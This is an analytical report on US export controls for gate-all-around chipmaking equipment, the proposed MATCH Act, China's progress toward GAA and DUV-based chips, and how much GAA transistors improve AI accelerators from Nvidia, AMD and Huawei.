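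Newsmax also noted that Hua Hong might replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. In The Straits Times' *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the letters but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. That coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because even if the letters covered every Lam factory in Malaysia, Tokyo Electron could still take Hua Hong's order, subject to Japanese law.

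### What the MATCH Act would change

Congress is considering a much broader response, the MATCH Act. Judging by *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the lead sponsor's office, the bill as introduced would have affected most GAA tools only when they went to the five Chinese chipmakers it named.

The House committee's version goes much further on the GAA steps. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) puts every tool in 3B001 and 3B002 on the list of "key chokepoint" equipment. These tools would need a license for any destination in China, with a presumption of denial. An exception covers existing foreign-owned fabs in China. The 28 nm fab that now has a fair chance of getting an epitaxy tool would lose that chance.

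The bill's minimum list is 3B001 as it stood on January 1, 2026, so the entry's 100:1 selectivity threshold, 685 °C limit and choice of titanium-aluminum carbide would all become part of a statute. BIS could add tools, but it could no longer correct an overbroad description to free a tool from the countrywide control, as it did with tungsten and cobalt. The etcher with 80:1 selectivity would stay outside the minimum list unless officials chose to add it.

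Officials can add equipment to the list if no country of concern makes equipment with comparable capabilities in high volume. In April, the benchmark was the global market leader's product. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) changed it to the products of the United States and its allies in general. If ChinaTalk is right about Chinese etching and deposition tools, some additions could fail this test. Tools already in 3B001 would stay on the list even if China learned to make them.

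Three other provisions would affect China's alternatives more than the list itself:

- Chinese toolmakers would count as restricted facilities. The presumption of denial would cover any item for them that is or can be put under US jurisdiction, so AMEC would lose the unlisted valves it can still buy. The bill also tells officials to consider chucks, radio-frequency generators and impedance-matching networks as chokepoints in their own right.
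- Servicing at restricted facilities would need a license. The definition includes remote help, training and "process adjustments", which would cover much of what a supplier does to get a recess or release recipe working.
- Any country that makes chokepoint equipment would count as an "allied supplier country". That takes in South Korea as well as Japan and the Netherlands.

The bill would give allied governments 240 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect, and the Commerce Secretary could extend this once by up to 60 days. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their tools. The bill lists several ways to do this, including removing license exemptions for allied countries, which could end the one that Japan and the Netherlands have had since December 2024.

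Both of Baumgartner's texts would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk wrote that the act would make tool controls nearly permanent. A Chinese toolmaker could reasonably plan to outlast either text.

The Senate has taken a softer line. In the bill as introduced there, the sponsors described a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, as the best route to alignment. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the act, describes the later Senate amendment as covering all immersion lithography systems and fabs tied to SMIC, Huawei and the large memory makers, with a 150-day deadline that could be extended by 90 days. If that description is right, the Senate text would do little about epitaxy or ALD tools bound for other Chinese fabs. The act's effect on GAA therefore depends heavily on which version goes into the final defense package.

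According to the same piece, the president can already press allies and should stay free to bargain. Its best example is from lithography, where the Dutch government took over licensing of two older ASML machines in September 2024, after the United States restricted them. That supports the case for patience, but the Dutch still allow servicing that American companies are barred from doing.

The Dutch government has openly objected to the MATCH Act applying to ASML's sales in China (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He first wanted the act removed from the defense bill, because its inclusion there made it much more likely to pass. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct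 appeal to Congress, The Hague Insider reported on December 5 (*Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

The dispute is mostly about lithography, but the House text would also cover ASM International's epitaxy and ALD tools. If the Netherlands and Japan accepted the controls, China would lose its best substitutes for American tools in every GAA step, along with many of the parts its own toolmakers need. If the United States imposed them over their objections, it would have to enforce them against companies whose governments might not help, and those companies would have a reason to redesign their machines without American parts.

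## China's progress toward gate-all-around chips and the lithography limit

No Chinese fab is known to make GAA chips in volume. China's most advanced logic process in late 2026 is N+3, a FinFET process from the foundry SMIC. Researchers in Beijing announced working GAA transistors in September 2026, but these are far from being a product. Chinese fabs also lack EUV lithography, which Samsung, TSMC and Intel all use for their GAA chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the controls on GAA steps.

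### SMIC's N+3 process

The first chip known to use N+3 was the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, identified the process from measurements in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). SMIC does not seem to have moved to a newer process since then. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in October 2026, has a compute die made on N+3 bonded to a second die made on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

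*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) has the most detailed public measurements. It compares the Kirin 9030 with a phone chip made on TSMC's N6. Pitch is the distance from one line to the next. M0, M1 and M2 are the lowest wiring layers, counted upward from the transistors, and cell height is the height of the rows in which designers arrange logic.

| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
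|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, even though N6 uses some EUV and N+3 uses only DUV. SMIC achieved this partly by placing contacts directly over the working part of the gate, which makes the cell shorter. N+3's fins are also taller and narrower than N6's, so SMIC appears to etch fins well. However, N6 is several generations old, and N+3 has 38 percent fewer transistors per square millimeter than the densest version of Intel's 18A, which is a GAA process.

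Ahmad and Wagner also report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. That would help explain how Hua Hong's Fab 6 could begin developing a 7 nm process in 2025.

### What is known about yield

There is no reliable public figure for N+3's yield. Asia Times cited a Financial Times report from about early 2024 in which experts put the yield of SMIC's 7 nm chips at less than a third of TSMC's for similar products. According to the same report, SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC. These figures predate N+3, and SMIC has had more than two years since then to improve.

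The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* reports that TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges" for N+3, mainly because of its tightly spaced wiring. He gave no yield figure. Huawei sells the chips in flagship phones, so the yield must be tolerable at the price Huawei is willing to pay.

Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited" and that phones compete for it with the company's Ascend AI chips (The Indian Express, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*). The shortage could come from low yield, too few machines or both, since doubling the yield produces as many good chips as doubling the number of wafers.

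A yield that is acceptable for phones can be very poor for AI processors, which are much larger. If defects fall at random, yields for two chip sizes are related by

Y₂ = Y₁^(A₂/A₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the areas. The Kirin 9030 has an area of about 140 mm². If half of those chips worked, only 5 percent of 600 mm² chips on the same process would be free of defects. AI chipmakers recover many of the others by switching off faulty sections.

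TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm chips without EUV, as TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out, so the lack of EUV alone does not explain SMIC's low 7 nm yield. If the yield gap in 2024 was really threefold, much of it probably came from SMIC's shorter experience and its limited access to other tools and to service engineers. A Chinese GAA process would face the same problems.

### The GAA transistors from IMECAS

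Ye Tianchun of IMECAS, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' microelectronics institute, made the September announcement at the IC World conference. The institute had built GAA transistors with stacked nanosheets using immersion DUV lithography, in which a layer of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV* (Shilov, 2026) gives on/off current ratios of 9.7×10⁵ and 7.6×10⁵, against a threshold of 5×10⁵. The two values are presumably for n-type and p-type transistors, since Báo Gia Lai's *Trung Quốc thử sản xuất chip dưới 3 nm*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes the work as CMOS, which combines both types.

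A transistor's on/off ratio is its current when on divided by its leakage current when off. Suppose each transistor carries 50 microamps when on. At a ratio of 9.7×10⁵, it leaks about 52 picoamps when off, so ten billion of them leak about half an amp, or roughly 0.4 watts at 0.7 volts. At a ratio of 10⁴, the same chip would waste 35 watts when idle. The reported ratios are therefore good enough for logic. They also show that the gate controls the channel well and that the insulator around the sheets has no serious leak.

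But a transistor with a hundredth of both the on-current and the leakage would have the same ratio and be far too slow. A longer gate or a larger voltage swing during the test also improves the ratio. Shilov notes that the institute did not disclose the gate pitch, metal pitch, sheet dimensions or transistor density. Without the gate pitch, it is impossible to tell whether these transistors would fit into a modern chip.

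Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML TSMC and imec bring industry ready 2D material transistors closer*, from June 2026, is a useful comparison. It describes transistors with channels made of sheets a few atoms thick instead of silicon, and gives their gate pitch (50 nm), the wafer size (300 mm) and the share of transistors with an on/off ratio above 10⁵ (94 percent). Similar figures from IMECAS would be much more informative than two ratios, which could come from its best devices.

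IMECAS had researched stacked nanosheets for years before the announcement, according to Xataka's *China acaba de lograr algo asombroso*. The epitaxy experiment by Li and colleagues was part of that work. Peking University has also built a GAA transistor, from a bismuth-based material, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university designed world's first silicon-free 2D GAAFET transistor*. That device has no silicon channel, so it provides little evidence about whether a Chinese fab could grow silicon-germanium layers and etch them out.

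Ye's career suggests that the next steps may take years. He was technical chief of the national program for chipmaking equipment and processes. In an interview, 科学网's *叶甜春：中国芯，从全面追赶到“你中有我* (2026), he explains that his team at IMECAS looked for patents that foreign chipmakers would need but had not yet filed. In 2016 a World Intellectual Property Organization report ranked the institute eleventh in the world by number of FinFET patents and first by their quality, but SMIC did not begin volume production of FinFETs until late 2019.

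### From one transistor to a product

A new type of transistor usually passes through four stages before reaching the market, and each stage reveals problems that may not have shown up in the previous one.

| Stage | What it adds | Chinese GAA evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working transistor | The structure can be built and switches properly | IMECAS, September 2026 |
| Working memory array | Millions of neighboring transistors match closely | None announced |
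| Test chip | Logic, memory and wiring work together at a useful speed | None announced |
| Volume production with good yield | The fab can repeat the process on thousands of wafers at an acceptable cost | None; SMIC's N+3 is a FinFET process |

Engineers like to start with memory because it is dense and regular, and because a tester can find exactly which cells fail. The usual type, SRAM, has six transistors per cell. If 94 percent of transistors worked, as in the ASML, TSMC and imec experiment, only 69 percent of cells would have six good ones, and spare rows and columns could not replace the nearly one-third that failed. If only one in a million transistors failed, a one-megabit array of about 6.3 million transistors would have about six bad cells, few enough for the spares to replace.

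The transistors in an SRAM cell also have to match, because the cell's two halves hold a bit by working against each other, and a small difference in threshold voltage can make the cell lose its data. Uneven sheet thickness, leftover silicon-germanium and gate metal that closes a gap too early all cause such differences. A memory array would therefore be a good test of the steps that the United States controls.

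IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries announced stacked nanosheet transistors in 2017. Samsung presented a 256-megabit GAA memory array in early 2021 and began volume production of GAA chips in June 2022, five years after the announcement. TSMC began volume production in late 2025. If IMECAS is where IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries were in 2017, and China matches Samsung's pace, Chinese volume production would begin in about 2031.

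That date is only a rough guide. Chinese engineers already know that the structure works and can study finished chips from TSMC and Samsung, which should save time. But Samsung could buy any tool it wanted and call in the supplier's engineers when something went wrong. Báo Gia Lai reports that the IMECAS work still needs testing on production lines before anyone can judge its commercial prospects.

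### Why a GAA transistor does not need EUV

The smallest dimensions in a GAA transistor, the thickness of the sheets and the height of the gaps between them, are vertical and come from film growth. Lithography sets the width of the sheets and the distance between gates, which can both be much larger. A laboratory can therefore use DUV to make a good GAA transistor if it leaves enough space around the transistor.

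Each of SMIC's N+3 transistors has two fins about 32 nm apart, which SMIC needs quadruple patterning to make. GAA removes this difficult pattern, because one wider strip of nanosheets could replace both fins. *Scaling Opportunities for Gate All Around and Beyond*, a 2023 IBM review, describes EUV as still simplifying GAA fabrication, especially the steps that form the transistors themselves. The review also discusses a future, higher-resolution version of EUV.

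Density is a different matter. The densities that Ahmad and Wagner give for N+3, N6 and two possible successors to N+3 all fit a simple rule:

density ≈ 1.47 / (gate pitch × cell height)

N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, which gives a density of about 113 million transistors per square millimeter. A GAA process with the same gate pitch and cell height would have the same density, though its chips might use less power or run faster.

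GAA could raise density indirectly by making room for a shorter cell. An analyst cited in TecnoAndroid's *Transistor GAA cinesi* suggests that SMIC could use the extra space to reduce the M0 tracks per cell from five to four, for a cell height of 198 nm. By the rule above, this would give about 131 million transistors per square millimeter at the current gate pitch, and 138 million if SMIC also reduced the gate pitch to 54 nm. The higher density is close to that of TSMC's 5 nm process but about a quarter below that of the densest version of Intel 18A.

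Ahmad and Wagner also arrive at 138 million for a future "N+4" process, but without changing the type of transistor. The process they describe would shrink the cell by placing n-type and p-type transistors closer together, as Intel and TSMC have done with FinFETs. SMIC therefore probably doesn't need GAA for its next increase in density. The wires are the harder problem with either type of transistor, and the analyst in TecnoAndroid makes the same point about M0 and the contact trenches below it.

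### How DUV makes such small patterns

The finest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about

p = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so the limit is 71 nm. Fabs stay a little above it, at around 76 to 80 nm. For current EUV machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, the theoretical limit is about 20 nm, although production pitches are larger.

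To get finer lines with DUV, a fab prints lines at a wide pitch, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. This leaves two lines of film for each original line, which halves the pitch. Engineers call this self-aligned double patterning. Repeating the process gives quadruple patterning, which can in principle turn an 80 nm pitch into 20 nm.

N+3 uses double patterning for M1 and M2 and quadruple patterning for M0 and the fins. At 38 nm for M1 and 40 nm for M2, both layers are already at the limit of double patterning. A shorter cell would require M2 at about 35 nm, so SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning for M2 too.

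After making long parallel lines, the fab has to cut them into separate wires. The cuts are often too close together to print in one DUV exposure, and the fab then needs several masks for one layer. It has to align each mask with the pattern already on the wafer, whereas the side films align themselves with the original lines.

The number of exposures depends heavily on the method. For a 28 nm metal pitch, roughly the pitch a 5 nm process needs, Chen counts three DUV masks when the cuts fall on a convenient grid (*SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*). For a 16 nm pitch, Chen counts six DUV masks, or two EUV and two DUV masks if the fab has both kinds of scanner (*Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*).

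If one EUV exposure is enough for the 28 nm layer, DUV requires two extra exposures in each of these examples. A process with ten such layers would need 20 extra exposures. The table shows the yield that would remain if each extra exposure independently spoiled a small share of chips.

| Chips lost per extra exposure | 10 layers (20 extra exposures) | 20 layers (40 extra exposures) |
|---|---|---|
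| 0.5% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% |

These percentages include only the extra losses, so the real yield would be lower. The loss rates are illustrative, and a fab can reduce them with practice.

Alignment is one reason the rate may be higher for finer patterns. If two masks each have an independent alignment error of 2 nm, the typical error between them is √2 × 2 nm, or 2.8 nm. That is 18 percent of the width of a 16 nm wire. The number of pairs to keep aligned also grows from one with two masks to up to 15 with six.

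Chen (2024) argues in *Application-Specific Lithography* that two DUV exposures still cost less and have higher throughput than one EUV exposure. According to Chen, TSMC showed both DUV and EUV versions of its 5 nm cell layout in 2019, though it chose EUV for production. Extra exposures become a serious burden when a process needs them on many layers. They also take up machines that could be making more wafers, which matters in China because advanced capacity is already short.

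Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, said in an interview described in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) that multi-patterning takes longer and costs more, so it suits specialized batches better than high-volume consumer chips. AI processors sell for far more than phone chips, so their buyers can probably tolerate a higher cost per wafer.

### Which limit is tighter now

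Lithography looks like the tighter limit in late 2026. The best evidence is that TSMC kept the FinFET through its 5 nm and 3 nm generations, both much denser than N+3, and changed to GAA only at 2 nm. SMIC could therefore make much denser chips with the transistor it already makes if it could print finer wires at a good yield. Removing every control on silicon-germanium etching would not help it print them.

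Chinese plans seem to follow the same order. A 2023 roadmap from a Shanghai group (Chen, *CSTIC 2023*) calls for a 5 nm generation made without EUV, with a metal pitch of about 30 nm and a gate pitch of about 50 nm, and replaces the FinFET only at 3 nm. N+3 has not quite reached the roadmap's 5 nm generation.

A good counterargument is that a better transistor is one of the few improvements left to SMIC, because lithography limits density. GAA at today's 57 nm gate pitch could reduce leakage and allow a lower operating voltage, which would be valuable for AI chips even if the number of transistors stayed the same. Huawei is already looking for gains that do not require finer patterns, such as stacking logic dies. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, Chen also sees signs in an SMIC patent application that the company now prioritizes flexible layouts over maximum density. If SMIC made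 GAA chips at a loose pitch, the controls on GAA steps could become the main obstacle even while EUV remained out of reach.

The two limits may also change at different speeds. Yu said in October that Chinese manufacturers were still working toward EUV. If they succeeded, the lithography limit would loosen for every chip, and manufacturers with EUV would soon want GAA as well. A control that makes little difference today could then delay China by years, unless Chinese toolmakers had already learned to make the release etchers and epitaxy reactors.

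### How to tell whether the GAA controls cause delay

Evidence that the controls delayed a Chinese GAA chip would have to trace the delay to the controlled steps. A late chip is not enough, because SMIC may not want one yet. One sign would be a Chinese memory array that failed mainly because of leftover silicon-germanium or sheets of uneven thickness, while its wiring and contacts worked. Cross-sections of the failed cells would show these defects, although a fab has little reason to publish them.

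If SMIC released its channels in a wet bench, or used an etcher with a selectivity of 80:1 and grew thicker sheets to make up for the material lost in etching, that would also suggest it could not get the tools it preferred. The transistors might still work, in which case the control would have raised SMIC's costs without stopping production. Unusually high prices for second-hand release etchers would be another sign that the tools were hard to get.

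The most useful missing fact about the IMECAS transistors is whether foreign or Chinese machines performed the epitaxy and the release etch. Press reports identify the lithography as DUV but do not name the tools used for those two steps. If both were foreign tools the institute bought before the October 2023 controls, the result shows that its researchers can run the process, but not that a Chinese fab could now equip a production line. SMIC developed N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware. If IMECAS used Chinese machines for both steps, the controls will lose their effect sooner than the lack of a Chinese GAA product suggests.

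## How much AI chips gain from gate-all-around transistors

Nvidia sells more AI processors than any other company, and its newest ones still use FinFETs, so Chinese AI chips are behind mainly for reasons other than the type of transistor. AMD, a smaller American rival, switched to GAA in July 2026. How long those other reasons matter most depends on how much GAA improves AI chips and on whether China can get the same computing power in other ways.

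### AI chips by transistor type

AMD lists both "TSMC 2nm" and "3nm FinFET" for the Instinct MI455X, a chip in its MI400 series. According to Jon Peddie Research, TSMC makes the eight dies that do the computing on N2, its first GAA process, and two dies for memory traffic and cache on N3P, a FinFET process. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and large AI chips combine several in one package.)

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that Nvidia uses N3P for the two large dies in Rubin, its current generation. TweakTown reports that Rubin Ultra will stay on TSMC's N3 family and that the next generation, Feynman, will use a newer GAA process called A16. Nvidia would therefore skip N2. Feynman might not be entirely GAA, because A16 capacity is so short that Nvidia reportedly plans to use it only for the most important die and N3P for some of the others (魏,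 *台積電A16產能塞爆 傳輝達Feynman為此改設計*).

| Chip | Process for the compute dies | Transistor | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | TSMC N2 | GAA | Released July 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC N3P | FinFET | 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | TSMC N3 family | FinFET | 2027 or 2028 |
| Nvidia Feynman | TSMC A16 | GAA | Expected in the second half of 2028 |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | Disputed | Unsettled | 2026 |
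| Huawei Ascend 950 and 960 | SMIC N+3 | FinFET | 2026 and 2027 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Probably SMIC N+4 | Probably FinFET | Late 2028 |

Tom's Hardware reports that Google's chips use TSMC's N3 family of processes, while heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* says the compute dies apparently use a 2 nm process.

AMD's and Nvidia's current chips show that GAA does not yet give AI chips a decisive advantage. AMD's MI455X, which uses GAA, has 320 billion transistors and a peak of 40.3 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) in a 4-bit number format. Nvidia's Rubin, which uses the older FinFET design, has 336 billion transistors and delivers 50 petaflops when running trained models (inference), according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The companies may not count operations in the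 same way. Epoch AI, a research group, uses 38 petaflops for Rubin Ultra and calls that a slight improvement on Rubin, which would put Rubin a little below the MI455X. By either estimate, the two chips perform roughly the same.

Most of the 72 percent increase in transistors over AMD's previous generation must have come from changes other than N2, such as more silicon in the package and newer processes for the supporting dies. TSMC claims that N2 fits only about 15 percent more transistors into the same chip area than N3E, an earlier version of N3P. ServeTheHome, however, credits N2 with much of the increase.

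### How much of the gain comes from the transistor

Foundries usually state a new process's benefit as either extra speed at the same power or lower power at the same speed. A designer can choose one gain or part of each, but not both in full. The table gives TSMC's own figures, except those for the change from N3E to N2, which come from Tom's Hardware.

| Change of process | Main difference | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density |
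|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | Denser, still FinFET | About 20% higher | Over 30% lower | Logic 1.6× |
| N3E to N2 | FinFET to GAA | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | Chip 1.15× |
| N3E to N2P | FinFET to improved GAA | 18% higher | 36% lower | Logic 1.2×, chip 1.15× |
| N2P to A16 | Adds backside power | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | Chip up to 1.10× |
| N2 to A14 | Denser GAA | Up to 15% higher | Up to 30% lower | Logic over 1.2× |

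Backside power runs the power supply wires along the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. N2P and A16 both have nanosheets, but only A16 has backside power, so the difference between them is a fair measure of what backside power adds. None of the 36 percent saving from N3E to N2P comes from backside power.

The effect of the new transistor is harder to separate from that of denser patterning. Between N5 and N3E, TSMC increased logic density 1.6 times and cut power by about 30 percent without changing the type of transistor. If power falls with density at the same rate, a FinFET process with 1.2 times the density of N3E would save about 13 percent. The rest of the saving, 14 to 20 percent for N2 and 26 percent for N2P, would come from the transistor and anything else TSMC also changed.

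This split relies on a single FinFET comparison, and TSMC also improved its wiring for N2. Still, TrendForce's *TSMC Reveals N2 Nanosheet Details* (2024) also attributes the gains mainly to GAA, and the physics supports this. Better gate control allows a lower voltage, and switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so a drop from 0.70 to 0.60 volts cuts switching energy by 27 percent.

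The advantage is largest at low voltage. Compared with FinFETs, TSMC's nanosheets allow clock speeds about 20 percent higher at 0.5 to 0.6 volts and cut standby power by about 75 percent at 0.5 volts, according to Tom's Hardware. The standby saving matters more for phones, which are idle most of the time, than for AI processors, which their owners try to keep busy.

### A data center with a fixed power supply

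Suppose a data center has a fixed power supply, and the logic in its chips uses all of it. If that logic needs 36 percent less power at the same speed, the operator can run 1/0.64 times as many chips, or 56 percent more.

In reality, logic uses only part of the power. Cooling and power conversion might take 17 megawatts, leaving 83 for the machines. If networking, storage and ordinary processors use 20 percent of those 83 megawatts, and memory and input-output links use 30 percent of what remains, the logic in the AI chips gets 56 percent of the machines' power, or about 46 megawatts. The gain in computation is then

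gain = 1 / (1 − f × s) − 1

where f is the logic's share of the machines' power and s is the fraction of logic power saved. With f at 0.56 and s at 0.36, the gain is 25 percent.

Memory and networking reduce the gain because every additional chip needs its own memory and links, and a better logic process does little to reduce the power these use. Cooling limits how much power is available for computing, but it doesn't change the percentage gained from GAA, because the machines still turn 83 megawatts into heat after the upgrade and need the same amount of cooling.

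The next table extends the calculation to a second generation, from N3E through N2P to A16. The savings compound, so logic power falls by 46 to 49 percent in total.

| Logic's share of the machines' power | Extra computation after one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 84–95% |
| 56% | 25% | 34–38% |
| 20% | 8% | 10–11% |

An operator who stayed on FinFETs would fall further behind with each generation, but by less each time. As logic uses less power, memory and networking make up more of the total, so the same percentage saving on logic reduces total power by less. Only part of the gap comes from the transistor. If GAA saves 14 to 26 percent of logic power, as the rough split suggests, it provides 9 to 17 percent more computation for the same total power in the case where logic uses 56 percent of it.

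The bottom row is based on a figure from Huawei. Tingbo He, who runs its chip business, wrote in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) that data movement uses over 80 percent of the energy in a large AI cluster. Some of that movement happens inside the logic dies, where GAA helps, so 20 percent is probably too low for the share of energy that GAA affects.

### Whether cheap power and larger clusters can compensate

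The calculation assumes that power is the limit. If electricity is plentiful, an operator without GAA chips can use more of it. An AI chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, uses about $920 of electricity a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $3,700 over four years. Saving 20 percent of that is worth about $740, which is little compared with the price of Nvidia's B300, the generation before Rubin, which Epoch AI puts at roughly $40,000. The power saved by GAA is therefore valuable mainly to operators who cannot get a larger grid connection.

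SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng argues that buyers should judge a system by whether it reaches the performance they need, whatever the node of its chips. He says Chinese logic chips already perform at 7 nm and 5 nm levels and that designers can gain more by stacking chips and cutting delays across the whole system. ChinaTechNews reports that he also points out heat and efficiency problems in some commercial 5 nm and 4 nm processors.

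Xie is right that the node is a poor measure of an AI system. Nvidia likewise describes Rubin as treating "the data center, not a single GPU server, as the unit of compute". But a company with better transistors can improve the rest of its system too, so China could make progress through such improvements without necessarily closing the gap.

Huawei has increased cluster size the most. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips through a fast internal network, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack, and its next system links 8,192. All the chips in the Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei cannot do that with thousands of chips, so it groups 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data that crosses between pods may be delayed on shared links. The system works well if software keeps most of the traffic local, but Huawei has not published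 the measurements needed to judge how often that happens.

The software for Huawei's Ascend chips is also less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

Another option is to put more silicon in each package. Huawei plans a fourfold increase in performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, while SMIC's move from N+3 to N+4 should raise density by only 20 percent. The remaining factor of about 3.3 would have to come from larger dies, more dies per package or better designs. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and larger dies are probably riskier for Huawei because SMIC's yields are lower.

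### Huawei's LogicFolding plan

In May 2026 Huawei announced a more ambitious plan, which it calls LogicFolding. Designers split a circuit between two stacked layers of transistors and join the layers by hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads on two wafers directly together. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of crossing a long stretch of the chip. Huawei (2026) said it would first use the method in that autumn's Kirin phone chips and expected its high-end chips to reach a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

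Huawei's phone chip gives some evidence that folding works. Its density reportedly rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimeter on the same process node, and its maximum clock frequency rose by nearly 13 percent. Wires in one representative processor core were about 30 percent shorter. Huawei folded only the most important signal paths, so later chips could gain more.

The size of these gains is less clear. When the phone launched, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that its chip was 28 percent denser than the previous one, while He's figures imply 54 percent. He's starting density of 155 is also well above the 113 that Ahmad and Wagner give for SMIC's N+3, so the two probably use different counting methods. The paper reports a 41 percent gain in power efficiency, which would mean 29 percent less power for the same work. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law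 V2 Paper* instead describes a 41 percent reduction in power.

Even a 29 percent saving is comparable to what N2 offers over N3E, so folding could in principle make up for one generation of GAA. However, it has three weaknesses as a substitute in AI chips:

- **Wafers.** Huawei counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. A fully folded chip has twice the silicon under the same footprint, so folding saves space in the package but not wafers.
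- **Heat.** Two full layers that each use 29 percent less power still produce 1.4 times as much heat per unit of footprint. A phone chip draws about 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds.
- **Yield.** Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137 mm² phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will too. For 800 mm² dies with the same density of defects, about 1 percent of stacks would work. Testing dies before bonding or including spare circuits could improve this a lot, but Huawei has yet to show that it can do either on a large AI chip.

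Huawei has answered the objection about heat in a September 2026 paper by He, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*. The paper argues from measurements on the Kirin that moving data uses most of a chip's energy, so shorter wires keep a folded chip cooler than critics expected. The argument is reasonable for a phone chip, but the measurements do not cover a chip drawing hundreds of watts. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* is more skeptical, finding little new in the plan and pointing to rising costs, heat and the demands on design software.

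He also acknowledges that faster computing does not guarantee lower energy use. He writes that a cluster that runs ten times faster on ten times the power would satisfy Huawei's scaling rule but exceed the grid's capacity.

Huawei does not plan to fold an Ascend chip until about 2030. Nvidia's chief executive has confirmed that Feynman will use stacked processors, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*, so by then Nvidia should have been stacking GAA dies for two years. Stacking and GAA work together, so a company with both keeps its advantage over one with only stacking.

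### Limits on memory, wafers and yield

The simplest way to compensate for weaker chips is to make more of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips for Nvidia. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's older H100 chip, those estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

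The tightest limit on Huawei's output is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which better transistors would not increase. HBM consists of stacks of DRAM that sit beside the logic dies and supply them with data. China's memory makers are only beginning to produce it in volume, and Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 to use Chinese HBM. Half of all Huawei's chips that year use slower memory, and most of the others use foreign HBM from a stockpile that should run out this year.

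Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM into two parts.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total advantage in computation | About 200× | About 100× |

By 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips accounts for nearly as much of the gap as its shortage of memory. GAA would reduce this weakness only slightly. If Huawei's chips ran 18 percent faster at the same power, the gain that TSMC claims for N2P, the ninefold advantage would shrink to 7.6-fold. Most of the advantage comes from other factors, such as the amount and density of logic in each package and the design of the chip.

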